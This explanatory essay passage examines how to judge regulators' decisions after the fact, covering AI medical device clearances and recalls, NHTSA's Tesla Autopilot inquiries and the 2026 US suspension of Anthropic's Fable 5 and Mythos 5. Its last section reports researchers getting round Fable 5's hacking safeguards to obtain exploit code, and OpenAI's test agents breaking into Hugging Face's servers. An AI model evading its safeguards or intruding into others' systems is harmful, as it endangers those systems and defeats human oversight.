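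The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison between two products. Suppose two chatbots have a million users each. Users of the first have 20 conversations each, and it causes 40 serious incidents. Users of the second have 2 conversations each, and it causes 10. The first causes four times as many incidents per user but less than half as many per conversation, with 2 per million against 5. The rate per user is more useful for judging how much harm a clearance allowed, and the rate per conversation for judging how safely the company designed the product. For cars the usual denominator is miles, although a crash rate per mile also depends on where people drive.

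A system's error rate should also be compared with that of whatever it replaced. A scan-reading tool that misses 5% of strokes does better than doctors who miss 8% working alone, but worse than doctors who miss 3%. The comparison should use the miss rate of doctors working with the tool, because they may catch its errors or trust it too much. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians an explanation of the advice did not significantly help.

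### Clearance by similarity to an earlier device

The FDA instead usually compares a new device with a similar one that is already legal to sell, called the predicate. Under the 510(k) procedure, the company names the predicate and shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it in intended use, safety, effectiveness and other respects. The predicate can be a device that is no longer on the market, according to the FDA's *How to Find and Effectively Use Predicate Devices*. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,195 clearances of this kind among 1,247 AI devices, or 96%. The total number of AI devices has since passed 1,600, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

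Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation, told Reuters that makers of AI devices often cite predicates that had no AI. Small differences can also build up when each new device becomes a predicate for the next. If each of five successive tools misses one more stroke in a hundred than its predecessor, and the FDA treats each difference as negligible, the last tool misses five more in a hundred than the original device.

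The FDA can therefore apply the law correctly and still clear a tool that doesn't help patients, if the predicate didn't help them either. A reviewer should check separately whether the tool matched its predicate and whether patients did better with it than without it.

There is little evidence on how AI devices affect patients' health. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that companies had reported clinical studies for about half of the AI devices at authorisation, and only 2% of those studies were randomised. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. For 28 of the 34, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health. Only three measured an outcome such as death, serious illness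 or the ability to live independently.

Three is probably an undercount, because the researchers found registered trials through links on the FDA's pages and could have missed a trial that a hospital ran later. But even thirty would cover only about 2% of the devices. For nearly all of them, a reviewer has to rely on weaker evidence, such as recalls.

### What recalls can and can't prove

The best-known study of recalls is *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a research letter in JAMA Health Forum (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025). The researchers searched the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for 950 AI devices and found 182 recall events affecting 60 of them. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the events, and 79 of the 182 (43%) came within a year of clearance.

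The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" these numbers. Ren, Zheng and colleagues later studied a largely overlapping set of devices and found somewhat fewer recalls (*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Devices studied | 950 | 903 |
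| Devices with a recall | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43% of recall events within a year of clearance | Median of 458 days from authorisation to recall |
| Link with missing clinical evidence | Odds of a recall 2.8 times as high (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7) | Recall rate 1.39 times as high (95% interval 0.84 to 3.52) |

In Lee and colleagues' study, 43% is the share of AI device recalls that came within a year of clearance. Only 3.4% of the AI devices were recalled in their first year. Reuters described the 43% as about twice the recall rate of all devices cleared under similar rules, but the study was comparing the share of recalls that came early. That share is high partly because many of the devices are new. The FDA authorised 253 of them in 2024 alone, and a device cleared that year could not yet have had a late recall.

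First recalls still come disproportionately early in the letter's survival estimates, which allow for this difference in follow-up time. About 3.4% of devices had their first recall in year one, about 1.6% a year over the next two years, and about 0.9% a year over the two after that.

The link between recalls and missing clinical evidence is less certain. In Ren and colleagues' data, 7.8% of devices without a clinical study had a recall, compared with 2.6% of devices with one. The gap was larger between devices that combined software and hardware, at 12.1%, and software sold alone, at 2.1%. Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware, and their interval for missing clinical information includes no effect. Lee and colleagues did not make this adjustment. These studies don't establish that clinical testing prevents recalls, though it may well do so.

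Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study and accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another possibility is that public companies sell more units, so more customers can find the faults.

A recall doesn't prove that the clearance was wrong. The FDA uses the word whether a company removes a device or repairs it on site, and its *What is a Medical Device Recall?* points out that customers do not always have to stop using the product. If a scan-reading tool helped 500 patients and failed 3 before a software update fixed it, refusing clearance would have been worse for patients. The clearance could still count as a mistake if a cheap test would have found the fault beforehand, because the FDA could then have required the fix first.

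The absence of a recall proves even less. Companies usually start recalls voluntarily, and the FDA rarely orders them. Someone also has to notice the fault. When a tool fails to flag a stroke, the doctor may miss it too, and then nobody blames the software. Ren and colleagues also searched the FDA's problem reports and safety notices from 18 European countries, and found mostly different devices from those recalled. Of the 43 devices with a recall, 22 appeared in neither source, while 56 devices that did appear had no recall.

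A hypothetical example shows how much a reviewer can learn from recalls. Suppose 10% of clearances are wrongful, and 20% of wrongfully cleared devices are later recalled, as are 5% of the others. In total, 6.5% of devices are recalled, close to the figure that Lee and colleagues found. A recall then raises the chance that a clearance was wrongful from 10% to 31%. The absence of a recall lowers it only to 8.6%, because 80% of wrongfully cleared devices are never recalled.

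### When nothing has gone wrong

For rare and severe harms, a reviewer will often have a system with no known incidents. How reassuring this is depends on how many times people have used it. Let *p* be the chance of serious harm in each deployment. If deployments are independent, the chance that *n* of them all pass quietly is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

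(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives the rule of three:

upper 95% bound on *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 deployments with no observed harm, the harm rate could still be as high as 1%, because even at that rate, 300 deployments would show no harm about one time in twenty.

Whether a bound of 1% is good enough depends on the threshold for intervening. If the threshold is 1%, 300 quiet deployments are just enough to support the clearance. If it is 0.01%, the reviewer needs about 30,000.

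The rule assumes that someone would notice every harmful event. If people notice only one in ten, the bound becomes ten times as high, so 300 deployments with no reported harm are consistent with a rate as high as 10%. The rule also assumes that deployments fail independently, which is doubtful for software. If 300 hospitals run the same tool and it works badly with a new type of scanner, they may all have trouble in the same month. Their earlier records are weak evidence about how the tool works with the new scanner, and for that question the reviewer has closer to one trial than 300.

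A single disaster is also weaker evidence about the rate of serious harm than it seems. If one of the 300 deployments causes serious harm, the upper bound on that rate rises only from 1% to about 1.6%. The details of the disaster may be more useful, because they can reveal a fault that is likely to recur.

Comparing two small rates takes even more data. Suppose doctors alone miss one stroke per 1,000 scans, and doctors with a new tool miss two. A study would need about 23,500 scans in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If a harm might happen only once in the lifetime of a frontier model, a reviewer can't get a usable rate by waiting for more data. The reviewer then has to judge the probability officials assigned to the harm at the time and their evidence for it.

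### Near misses

A near miss is an error that could have hurt someone but didn't, such as a wrong dose that a nurse notices in time. Because near misses should be more common than injuries, a reviewer can learn from them sooner. A rough estimate multiplies them by the share that would normally end in harm:

expected harm = near misses × chance that each leads to harm

The second number is usually a guess, and a bad guess can be very misleading. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study in 16 Kenyan clinics where a language model advised staff. Reviewers found actively harmful advice in 115 of 1,469 patient visits (7.8%), and in 67 of those cases the advice ended up in the final notes. If one in ten of those 67 cases had led to serious injury, the serious injury rate would have been almost 0.5% of visits.

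A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found nothing close to the serious injury rate of almost 0.5% estimated from near misses. If about half the patients were in the group with AI advice, that rate would have meant around 22 serious injuries. The researchers reported no serious harm that they attributed to the advice, and found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days. The estimate was probably much too high, although a 14-day trial could have missed slower harms.

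Near-miss counts also depend on whether people notice and report them. In a set of 266 reports about machine-learning devices, cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 16% described harm and 4% described near misses. Since near misses should outnumber injuries, most of them evidently never reach the database. A hospital that starts encouraging staff to report near misses will therefore appear to become more dangerous. If staff come to trust a tool and stop checking it, they will catch fewer errors, so the near-miss count will fall while the danger rises.

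People may also disagree about what counts as a near miss. The FDA received at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses, and none mentioned an injury. According to Tuoi Tre News, Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the other reports to problems with how the data appeared on screen. If a confusing display causes a doctor to overlook a dangerous rhythm, that is still a near miss, so a reviewer should probably count those cases too.

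Near misses are most useful when they share a cause with the harm the reviewer fears. A robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone is good evidence about the risk to children near school buses. A chatbot's frequent small factual errors are weak evidence of whether it would help someone plan a cyberattack.

### Choosing the outcomes before the results are known

With this many outcomes available, an evaluator can reach almost any verdict by choosing among them afterwards. From the same 1,469 visits, a critic of the Kenyan system could cite the 7.8% in which reviewers found harmful advice, and a defender could cite the 8.0% in which they judged that the advice fully removed an existing risk.

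Evaluators have just as much freedom in choosing the time window. Suppose a hospital tool harms 6 more patients than it helps in its first six months, while staff learn to use it. It then helps 16 more than it harms over the following year. After that its accuracy declines because the patients have changed, and it harms 15 more than it helps over the next 18 months. At six months the clearance looks wrong (−6), at 18 months it looks right (+10), and at three years it looks wrong again (−5).

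As an example of such a change, Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a prediction model in the US Veterans Health Administration that produced more false alarms over time. A short window would also miss many recalls, since more than half of those in Ren and colleagues' study came over a year after authorisation.

A reviewer can make this mistake unintentionally, because false effects become likely when a study runs many tests, as the first study of Italy's ChatGPT block did. If a reviewer checks seven outcomes over three time windows, a tool that makes no difference to patients will appear to have at least one effect about two times in three, assuming the 21 tests are independent.

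To fix this, the authority should write down, on the day it decides, what it will count and what result would show that it was wrong. For a stroke-detection tool, it might compare missed strokes per 1,000 scans over two years in hospitals with the tool and similar hospitals without it, with at least 30,000 scans in each group. It might specify that the clearance was a mistake if hospitals with the tool missed significantly more strokes, unless faster treatment clearly outweighed the increase. It should also record the software version, because the company may change the product during those two years. One analysis that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite found that 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received software updates.

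Averages can hide harm to particular groups, as Mondal and Bhardwaj warn, so the authority should name in advance the groups it will examine separately. Of the 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, only 9 reported results for any subgroup.

A list of outcomes fixed in advance will leave out harms that nobody foresaw. If a tool injures people in an unexpected way, those injuries still count when a reviewer asks how the clearance turned out. But a weak pattern in one of fifty unplanned comparisons may be chance, so the reviewer should look for it again in new data before blaming anyone.

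Companies may also work towards whatever the authority has promised to measure. If the authority counts only missed strokes, a company can lower its count by making its tool flag nearly every scan, which would overwhelm doctors with false alarms. The authority can guard against this by also committing to count false alarms and the hours doctors spend checking them.

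## Was the US road safety agency right to close its first Tesla Autopilot inquiry?

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S on a Florida highway drove into the side of a tractor-trailer crossing its path, killing the Tesla's driver. The car was in Autopilot mode, which steers the car within its lane (a function called Autosteer) and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, while the driver is supposed to watch the road. Neither the driver nor the automatic emergency braking applied the brakes. NHTSA opened an inquiry, PE16-007, on 28 June and closed it on 19 January 2017.

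NHTSA reported that it had found no defect trend and that the crash rate of the Teslas it studied had dropped by almost 40% after they received Autosteer. The 40% figure was wrong, but closing the inquiry could still have been right.

### NHTSA's reasons

NHTSA's closing report, *ODI Resume* (2017), is mostly about braking and driver attention. NHTSA surveyed a dozen carmakers and several suppliers, and none said that its automatic braking was designed to stop for a vehicle crossing the road. On a test track, a Tesla and a Mercedes both avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to crossing traffic. By the industry's standards in 2016, then, Tesla's automatic braking was not defective.

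Driver attention was a harder question. The truck should have been visible for at least seven seconds before the crash. NHTSA called such long distractions "uncommon, but foreseeable", which matters legally because a car can be defective if it is dangerous under foreseeable misuse. The agency ordered Tesla to explain what kinds of misuse it had considered, and learned that Tesla's engineers had considered drivers who stop paying attention or fall asleep. In September 2016 Tesla had also changed the timing of its warnings and started switching Autopilot off for the rest of the drive if the driver ignored them. NHTSA concluded that Tesla appeared to have dealt with any unreasonable risk.

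NHTSA added that closing the inquiry was not a finding that no defect existed, and that it would keep monitoring the issue.

NHTSA's report gives the 40% figure one paragraph and a chart, and omits the numbers of crashes and miles behind it. The summary and conclusion don't mention the figure, but it was what many people remembered. Elon Musk quoted it on Twitter the same day, and a Bloomberg headline called Autopilot "vindicated".

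### How missing miles produced a 40% drop

Quality Control Systems Corp., a small research firm in Maryland, asked NHTSA for the data in February 2017. It sued in June, and NHTSA then refused the request, saying the data's release would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". After a court ruled against NHTSA's position, the government released the data in November 2018, 641 days after the request. The firm published its findings in *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019).

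NHTSA had calculated the number of crashes in which an airbag went off per mile driven, before and after Tesla installed Autosteer. To do this accurately, it needed each car's mileage at installation. It asked Tesla for that figure, but Tesla apparently supplied the last reading before installation and the first reading after it. For many cars, these readings were far apart or the earlier one was missing. NHTSA left out the miles in between but still counted the crashes that happened during them.

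Suppose 100 cars each drive 10,000 miles before an update and 10,000 miles after it, with two crashes in each period. The true rate is two crashes per million miles in both periods. If nobody recorded the earlier mileage for half of the cars, and an analyst treats it as zero, the "before" rate becomes two crashes in half a million miles, or four per million. The update then appears to have halved the crash rate, although the true rate didn't change.

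NHTSA's data had this problem on a large scale:

| Mileage readings | Cars | Crashes before | Million miles before | Crashes after | Million miles after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| One before and one after, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| First reading comes after installation | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
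| None around installation; NHTSA assumed the car came with Autosteer | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
| All cars, including 135 with other gaps | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

Based on the totals, the crash rate fell 39%, from 1.33 crashes per million miles before Autosteer was installed to 0.81 after. But 18 of the 86 earlier crashes involved cars for which NHTSA had counted no earlier miles. Some mileage around the time of installation was missing for 23,141 cars, more than half of the total.

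The effect of the missing mileage is easiest to see in the first two rows, where every car has some recorded mileage both before and after Autosteer. Together these cars had 68 crashes before Autosteer and 109 after. The gap in the second row is about 59 million miles, based on Quality Control Systems Corp.'s figures. The crash rate in these two rows fell by 41% if all those miles came after installation, rose by 71% if they all came before it, and rose by about 4% if they were split evenly. The firm found that the missing miles were concentrated among cars with the fewest recorded miles before Autosteer, which suggests that the "before" rate is the more inflated of the two. Even so, the data for these cars can't show whether crashes became more or less common.

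This criticism does not rely on hindsight, because NHTSA had the spreadsheet in January 2017 and could have found the problem by checking for crashes with no miles recorded. By May 2018, NHTSA was calling its own assessment "cursory".

### Why the 59% rise is unreliable too

For the 5,714 cars with complete mileage data, the crash rate rose 59% after Autosteer was installed, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. This calculation is better than NHTSA's because it leaves out no miles, but it is still a poor estimate of Autosteer's effect.

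There were only 32 crashes before installation and 64 after, so a standard 95% interval for the increase runs from about 4% to about 140%. The cars are also unusual. After installation, they crashed 80% more often per mile than the cars in the other three main groups, even though all of them had Autosteer by then. Something other than Autosteer must explain that difference, perhaps the people who bought these cars or the way Tesla recorded their mileage.

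The data also exclude cars destroyed before Autosteer came out, because they never received it, but include cars destroyed afterwards. Of the 86 cars that had an airbag crash before Autosteer, 83 were back on the road afterwards, which Quality Control Systems Corp. found remarkable. One likely reason is that the worst early crashes are missing. If 16 such crashes were missing from the complete group, the true increase would be about 6% instead of 59%.

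Automatic emergency braking biases the comparison in the opposite direction. Tesla turned on automatic braking and collision warnings before it released Autosteer, but after some of these cars were already on the road. Some of the "before" miles therefore lacked features that the "after" miles had. If automatic braking prevents crashes, the crash rate would have fallen even if Autosteer made no difference. Braking could explain part of a drop like the one NHTSA reported, but it can't explain a rise, and may have hidden part of one. For example, if half of the "before" miles lacked automatic braking, and braking prevents a fifth of airbag crashes, the increase from all other causes would be 79%.

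Both the 40% and 59% figures also cover all the miles these cars drove, including those with Autosteer switched off. If a driver used Autosteer only on the motorway and crashed in a car park, that crash still counts as "after Autosteer".

Quality Control Systems Corp. acknowledged most of these limits and did not vouch for the data. In its statistical model, cars that drove more miles were less likely to have had a crash, the reverse of what one would expect. The company suggested that NHTSA could have used Teslas without Autopilot from the same models and years as a control group. That would have allowed a difference-in-differences study, since those cars received automatic braking too. But NHTSA had asked Tesla only about cars with Autopilot.

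Insurance data don't match either figure well. The firm cites a 2018 analysis by the Highway Loss Data Institute, which studies insurance claims. Enabling Autopilot on the Model S was associated with 13% fewer collision claims, but no significant change in claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property.

### Could NHTSA have closed the inquiry without the statistic?

The best defence of the closure is that it didn't depend on the 40% figure. Without that figure, NHTSA still knew that no carmaker's automatic braking could handle a crossing truck and that Tesla had just tightened its warnings. It had also examined other Autopilot crashes in which an airbag went off, using logs subpoenaed from Tesla. In most of the incidents it reviewed, the driver and the system had less than three seconds to react. Stricter attention checks might have done little for those drivers. A forced recall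 of the 43,781 cars covered by the inquiry would have been hard to justify on this evidence.

The same file also contained evidence against closing the inquiry. Tesla's manual said that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, but drivers could switch it on anywhere. NHTSA listed restricting a system to suitable roads as something designers should consider. It also wrote that manufacturers must design "with the inattentive driver in mind", because drivers don't always follow instructions. The crash and mileage data that it requested from Tesla apparently ended on 8 July 2016, two months before the new warnings came out, so NHTSA accepted the fix without crash rates to show that it worked.

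NHTSA also had options between demanding a recall and simply closing the inquiry. It could have kept the inquiry open for another year to see how the new warnings performed, or closed it and required Tesla to report crashes and mileage regularly. Neither option would have taken cars off the road. Both would mainly have required staff time, so even a small chance of finding a serious defect could have justified either one. NHTSA promised to monitor the issue, but it didn't say what data it would collect or when it would look again.

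Of the three standards for a right decision, the closure does worst on process, because NHTSA published a prominent safety claim it had not properly checked. On reasonableness, the decision not to seek a recall in January 2017 is defensible, but the decision to stop investigating with no plan for collecting better data is much less so.

### What the second inquiry found

NHTSA opened a new inquiry after Teslas on Autopilot hit vehicles at emergency scenes, and upgraded it in June 2022 to an engineering analysis, EA22002. By then the agency could get much better data, including video from the cars' cameras and crash reports it had begun to require from manufacturers.

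For NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators reviewed 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. They set aside 489, for example because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot had been off or there was too little data. The remaining 467 fell into three types:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard. Thirteen of these were fatal, with 14 deaths.
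- In 145, the car lost its grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road.
- In 111, the driver seems to have switched off Autosteer by accident while the cruise control kept the car moving.

The count of 13 fatal crashes could be too low or too high. Investigators could not classify four other fatal crashes, and some of the 13 might have happened even without Autopilot, since people also get distracted in ordinary cars.

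Investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for more than ten in 19. By contrast, most of the incidents NHTSA reviewed in 2017 had developed in under three seconds. The two sets of crashes aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one included cases where another vehicle hit the Tesla. But the crashes officials reviewed in 2017 evidently did not show the pattern that later persuaded their successors.

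The later drivers had also satisfied Tesla's attention checks before they crashed. In 82% of the frontal crashes with usable data, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. One of the fatal crashes, in Virginia in July 2023, closely resembled the one in Florida seven years earlier. A Tesla at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path.

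NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the second inquiry, describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. Compared with rival systems, Autopilot was easy to switch on and did a lot of the driving, but did little to make sure the driver was watching. It also resisted drivers who tried to steer, and turned Autosteer off if they persisted, whereas rival systems let the driver steer and then resumed. NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot" for encouraging too much trust. In 2017, it had noted other countries' concerns about the name but declared the issue outside the scope of its first inquiry.

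NHTSA could have learned some of this in 2017. Officials could have tried the steering, considered the name and asked why the system worked on every road. But they lacked evidence from hundreds of crashes that these design choices mattered.

### The recall and the doubts about it

After NHTSA presented its findings, Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023 for 2,031,220 cars, nearly every car with Autopilot it had sold in the United States. A software update made the alerts larger on some models, suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings, and checked attention more strictly just after the driver switched Autopilot on and, off the highway, near traffic lights and stop signs. It also added an option to switch Autopilot on with one pull of a lever instead of two, so that overriding the steering would also turn off the cruise control.

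NHTSA closed EA22002 on 25 April 2024 and the same day opened a query, RQ24009, into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) for the query cites crashes in updated cars and preliminary test results. Its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), reports that engineers who covered the cabin camera found no difference in when warnings began under the old and new software. The single-pull option was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could turn it on or off, even while driving.

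The letter also lists 20 crashes of the three types in updated cars, nine of them frontal. That count alone is little evidence that the remedy failed. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of these types in the year to August 2023, and at that pace there would have been roughly 75 between the recall and the opening of the query. The difference doesn't show that the remedy prevented most of them, though, because the count of 20 was preliminary and not every car had the update yet.

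By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled (NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026)). NHTSA does not appear to have published a result for the query by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening it.

Much of the attention has moved to Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which also needs a driver's supervision. Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating how the system performs in poor visibility, and it has listed nine crashes, one of them fatal. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) reported that the inquiry became an engineering analysis in March 2026, covering 3.2 million vehicles.

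Fatal crashes have also continued. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counted 236 crashes in July 2026 that involved one of Tesla's driver-assistance systems, four of them fatal. In August a 2021 Model Y crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed the driver of an oncoming car. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control, but Tesla told NHTSA that its driver-assistance system was engaged (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further cases.

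These reports are weak evidence about the recall. They combine Autopilot with Full Self-Driving, and a record number of crashes could reflect more miles driven. Manufacturers must report a fatal crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, whether or not the system contributed. The public versions are heavily redacted, so outsiders often can't tell which system was on or what it did.

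### Would earlier action have prevented crashes?

To blame the 2017 closure for the 13 fatal frontal crashes that NHTSA later identified, one would have to show that a longer inquiry would have led to stricter controls, that Tesla would have kept them in its later cars, and that they would have prevented the crashes.

The later cars make a large difference. The first inquiry covered about 2% as many vehicles as the recall did, and Tesla changed Autopilot's hardware in October 2016, before the inquiry closed. A rough estimate is:

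crashes prevented = 211 × share of crashes in cars with the stricter controls × share of those crashes that the controls would prevent

Suppose the controls would have prevented half of the crashes in cars that had them. If only the original cars had them, and those cars had 2% of the crashes, the controls would have prevented about two crashes. If Tesla had built them into 90% of its later fleet, they would have prevented about 95, perhaps six of them fatal. If they would have prevented only one crash in ten, that same 90% coverage would have prevented just 19. NHTSA's doubts about the 2023 remedy are a reason to take that lower rate seriously.

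Better data could narrow this range a great deal, and NHTSA has already asked Tesla for much of it. In a May 2024 letter, the agency requested the date each car received the recall update and the weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update. Because cars received the update on different dates, a researcher could compare frontal crashes per Autopilot mile in updated cars with those in cars still waiting for it. The study would also need crashes from police and insurance records, because Tesla generally learns of a crash automatically only if airbags or similar devices deploy, and airbags deploy in just 18% of crashes reported to the police. It would also have to count crashes with Autopilot off, because drivers annoyed by the new rules may have stopped using Autopilot and been no safer without it.

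Such a study could detect a large effect but not a small one. NHTSA counted 68 frontal crashes in the year to August 2023. An update that halved the rate would leave about 34 in a similar year, a drop that chance would be unlikely to explain. An update that cut the rate by a tenth would leave about 61, which nobody could distinguish from normal variation between years.

Even a clear result for 2024 would be indirect evidence about 2017, because the cars, the software and the drivers had changed. The September 2016 update, which NHTSA relied on when it closed the first inquiry, would be a closer test. Tesla's records might still show how often the original cars hit something in front of them, per mile driven with Autopilot on, before and after that update. A clear fall in that rate would support NHTSA's confidence in the fix and suggest that tightening the controls further might have saved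 lives. If the rate did not change, NHTSA closed its inquiry partly because of a fix that did not work, though a stronger one might have worked.

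## Were the US decisions on frontier models in mid-2026 right?

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic's frontier models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline three days after their release, then let them return 18 days after that. The department acted much faster than NHTSA, which spent almost seven months on its first Autopilot inquiry. In July, OpenAI released a competing model, GPT-5.6, after a federal review. That same week, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers.

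| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order for voluntary federal review of the most capable new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence before any foreign national can use either model, and Anthropic takes both offline |
| 26 June | Commerce lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI offers GPT-5.6 only to customers the government has approved |
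| 30 June | Commerce withdraws its controls on both models, and Fable 5 returns the next day |
| By 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data |

### A voluntary review and a compulsory licence

The White House's 2 June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government a model with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under the order, nothing in the scheme authorises a compulsory licence for new models. The law firm WilmerHale concluded in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the government would have no veto and that developers would still choose their own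 release dates.

Ten days later Commerce imposed a licence requirement anyway, under export-control law. It covered foreign nationals in every country, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce's legal basis was partly the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would get hold of the models. Mayer Brown's lawyers accepted in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that this risk had some factual basis, but they knew of no precedent for using it to justify a licence requirement that applied to every foreigner in the world.

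The review scheme remained legally voluntary. But in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). A company that refused a review after June therefore risked restrictions on its models, so it makes sense to treat the GPT-5.6 review as a clearance.

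### Why the government stopped the models

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for general use, so Anthropic added strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers got round these safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

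The government's side described a more serious problem. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. A senior official also complained that Anthropic had not taken the warning seriously. A source close to the company disputed this, saying that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked for Fable 5 to be taken down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

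Anthropic's attitude matters only if it changed the risk. If the company dismissed a serious warning, officials had reason to expect it to fix the problem slowly, which would make harm more likely. Irritation with its executives is not a reason to stop a model. A reviewer could probably settle much of this from records of the calls on 12 June.

Anthropic objected that evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the letter gave no specific details, that the government had offered only verbal evidence, and that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration were minor and already known. The company supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law. It also argued that no developer can yet make a model impossible to misuse, so the same standard would stop nearly all new frontier models. Reddie's *Commerce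 Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) likewise called perfect safeguards unattainable. That is a good argument against stopping a model over any bypass, however minor, but it doesn't rebut the claim that this bypass was unusually serious.

Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the letter and said the department had evaluated the risks of the model's spread. When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. He also confirmed that there had been no interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but the rules did not require an interagency review for this type of letter.

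The government might have harmed itself less if Commerce had consulted other agencies. The Defense Department's National Security Agency (NSA) was using the latest version of Mythos and was affected by the controls, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. Commerce may not have expected a rule about foreigners to cut off American users, but someone at the NSA could have asked how Anthropic would comply.

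### Could other models do the same?

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Commerce twelve questions (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The most useful one for a retrospective was whether other public models that remained unrestricted had the same capability. They also asked whether the department had tested all models against the same standard, and requested answers by 26 June. Kessler's reported testimony three weeks after that deadline did not provide an answer.

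Anthropic did part of the comparison itself and found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit code for one of them. If these results are right, taking Fable 5 offline kept very little from attackers, because they could have used other models.

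However, Anthropic's comparison covers only what was in Amazon's report. The researchers may not have tried anything harder once they had shown that the bypass worked. Suppose an official initially saw a 20% chance that the bypass opened up Mythos-level abilities. Suppose also that a bypass this serious had a 30% chance of producing a report with only findings that weaker models could match, while a narrow bypass was certain to produce one. After seeing the comparison, the official should lower the 20% to about 7%, which may still be too high when the possible harm is an attack on a power grid.

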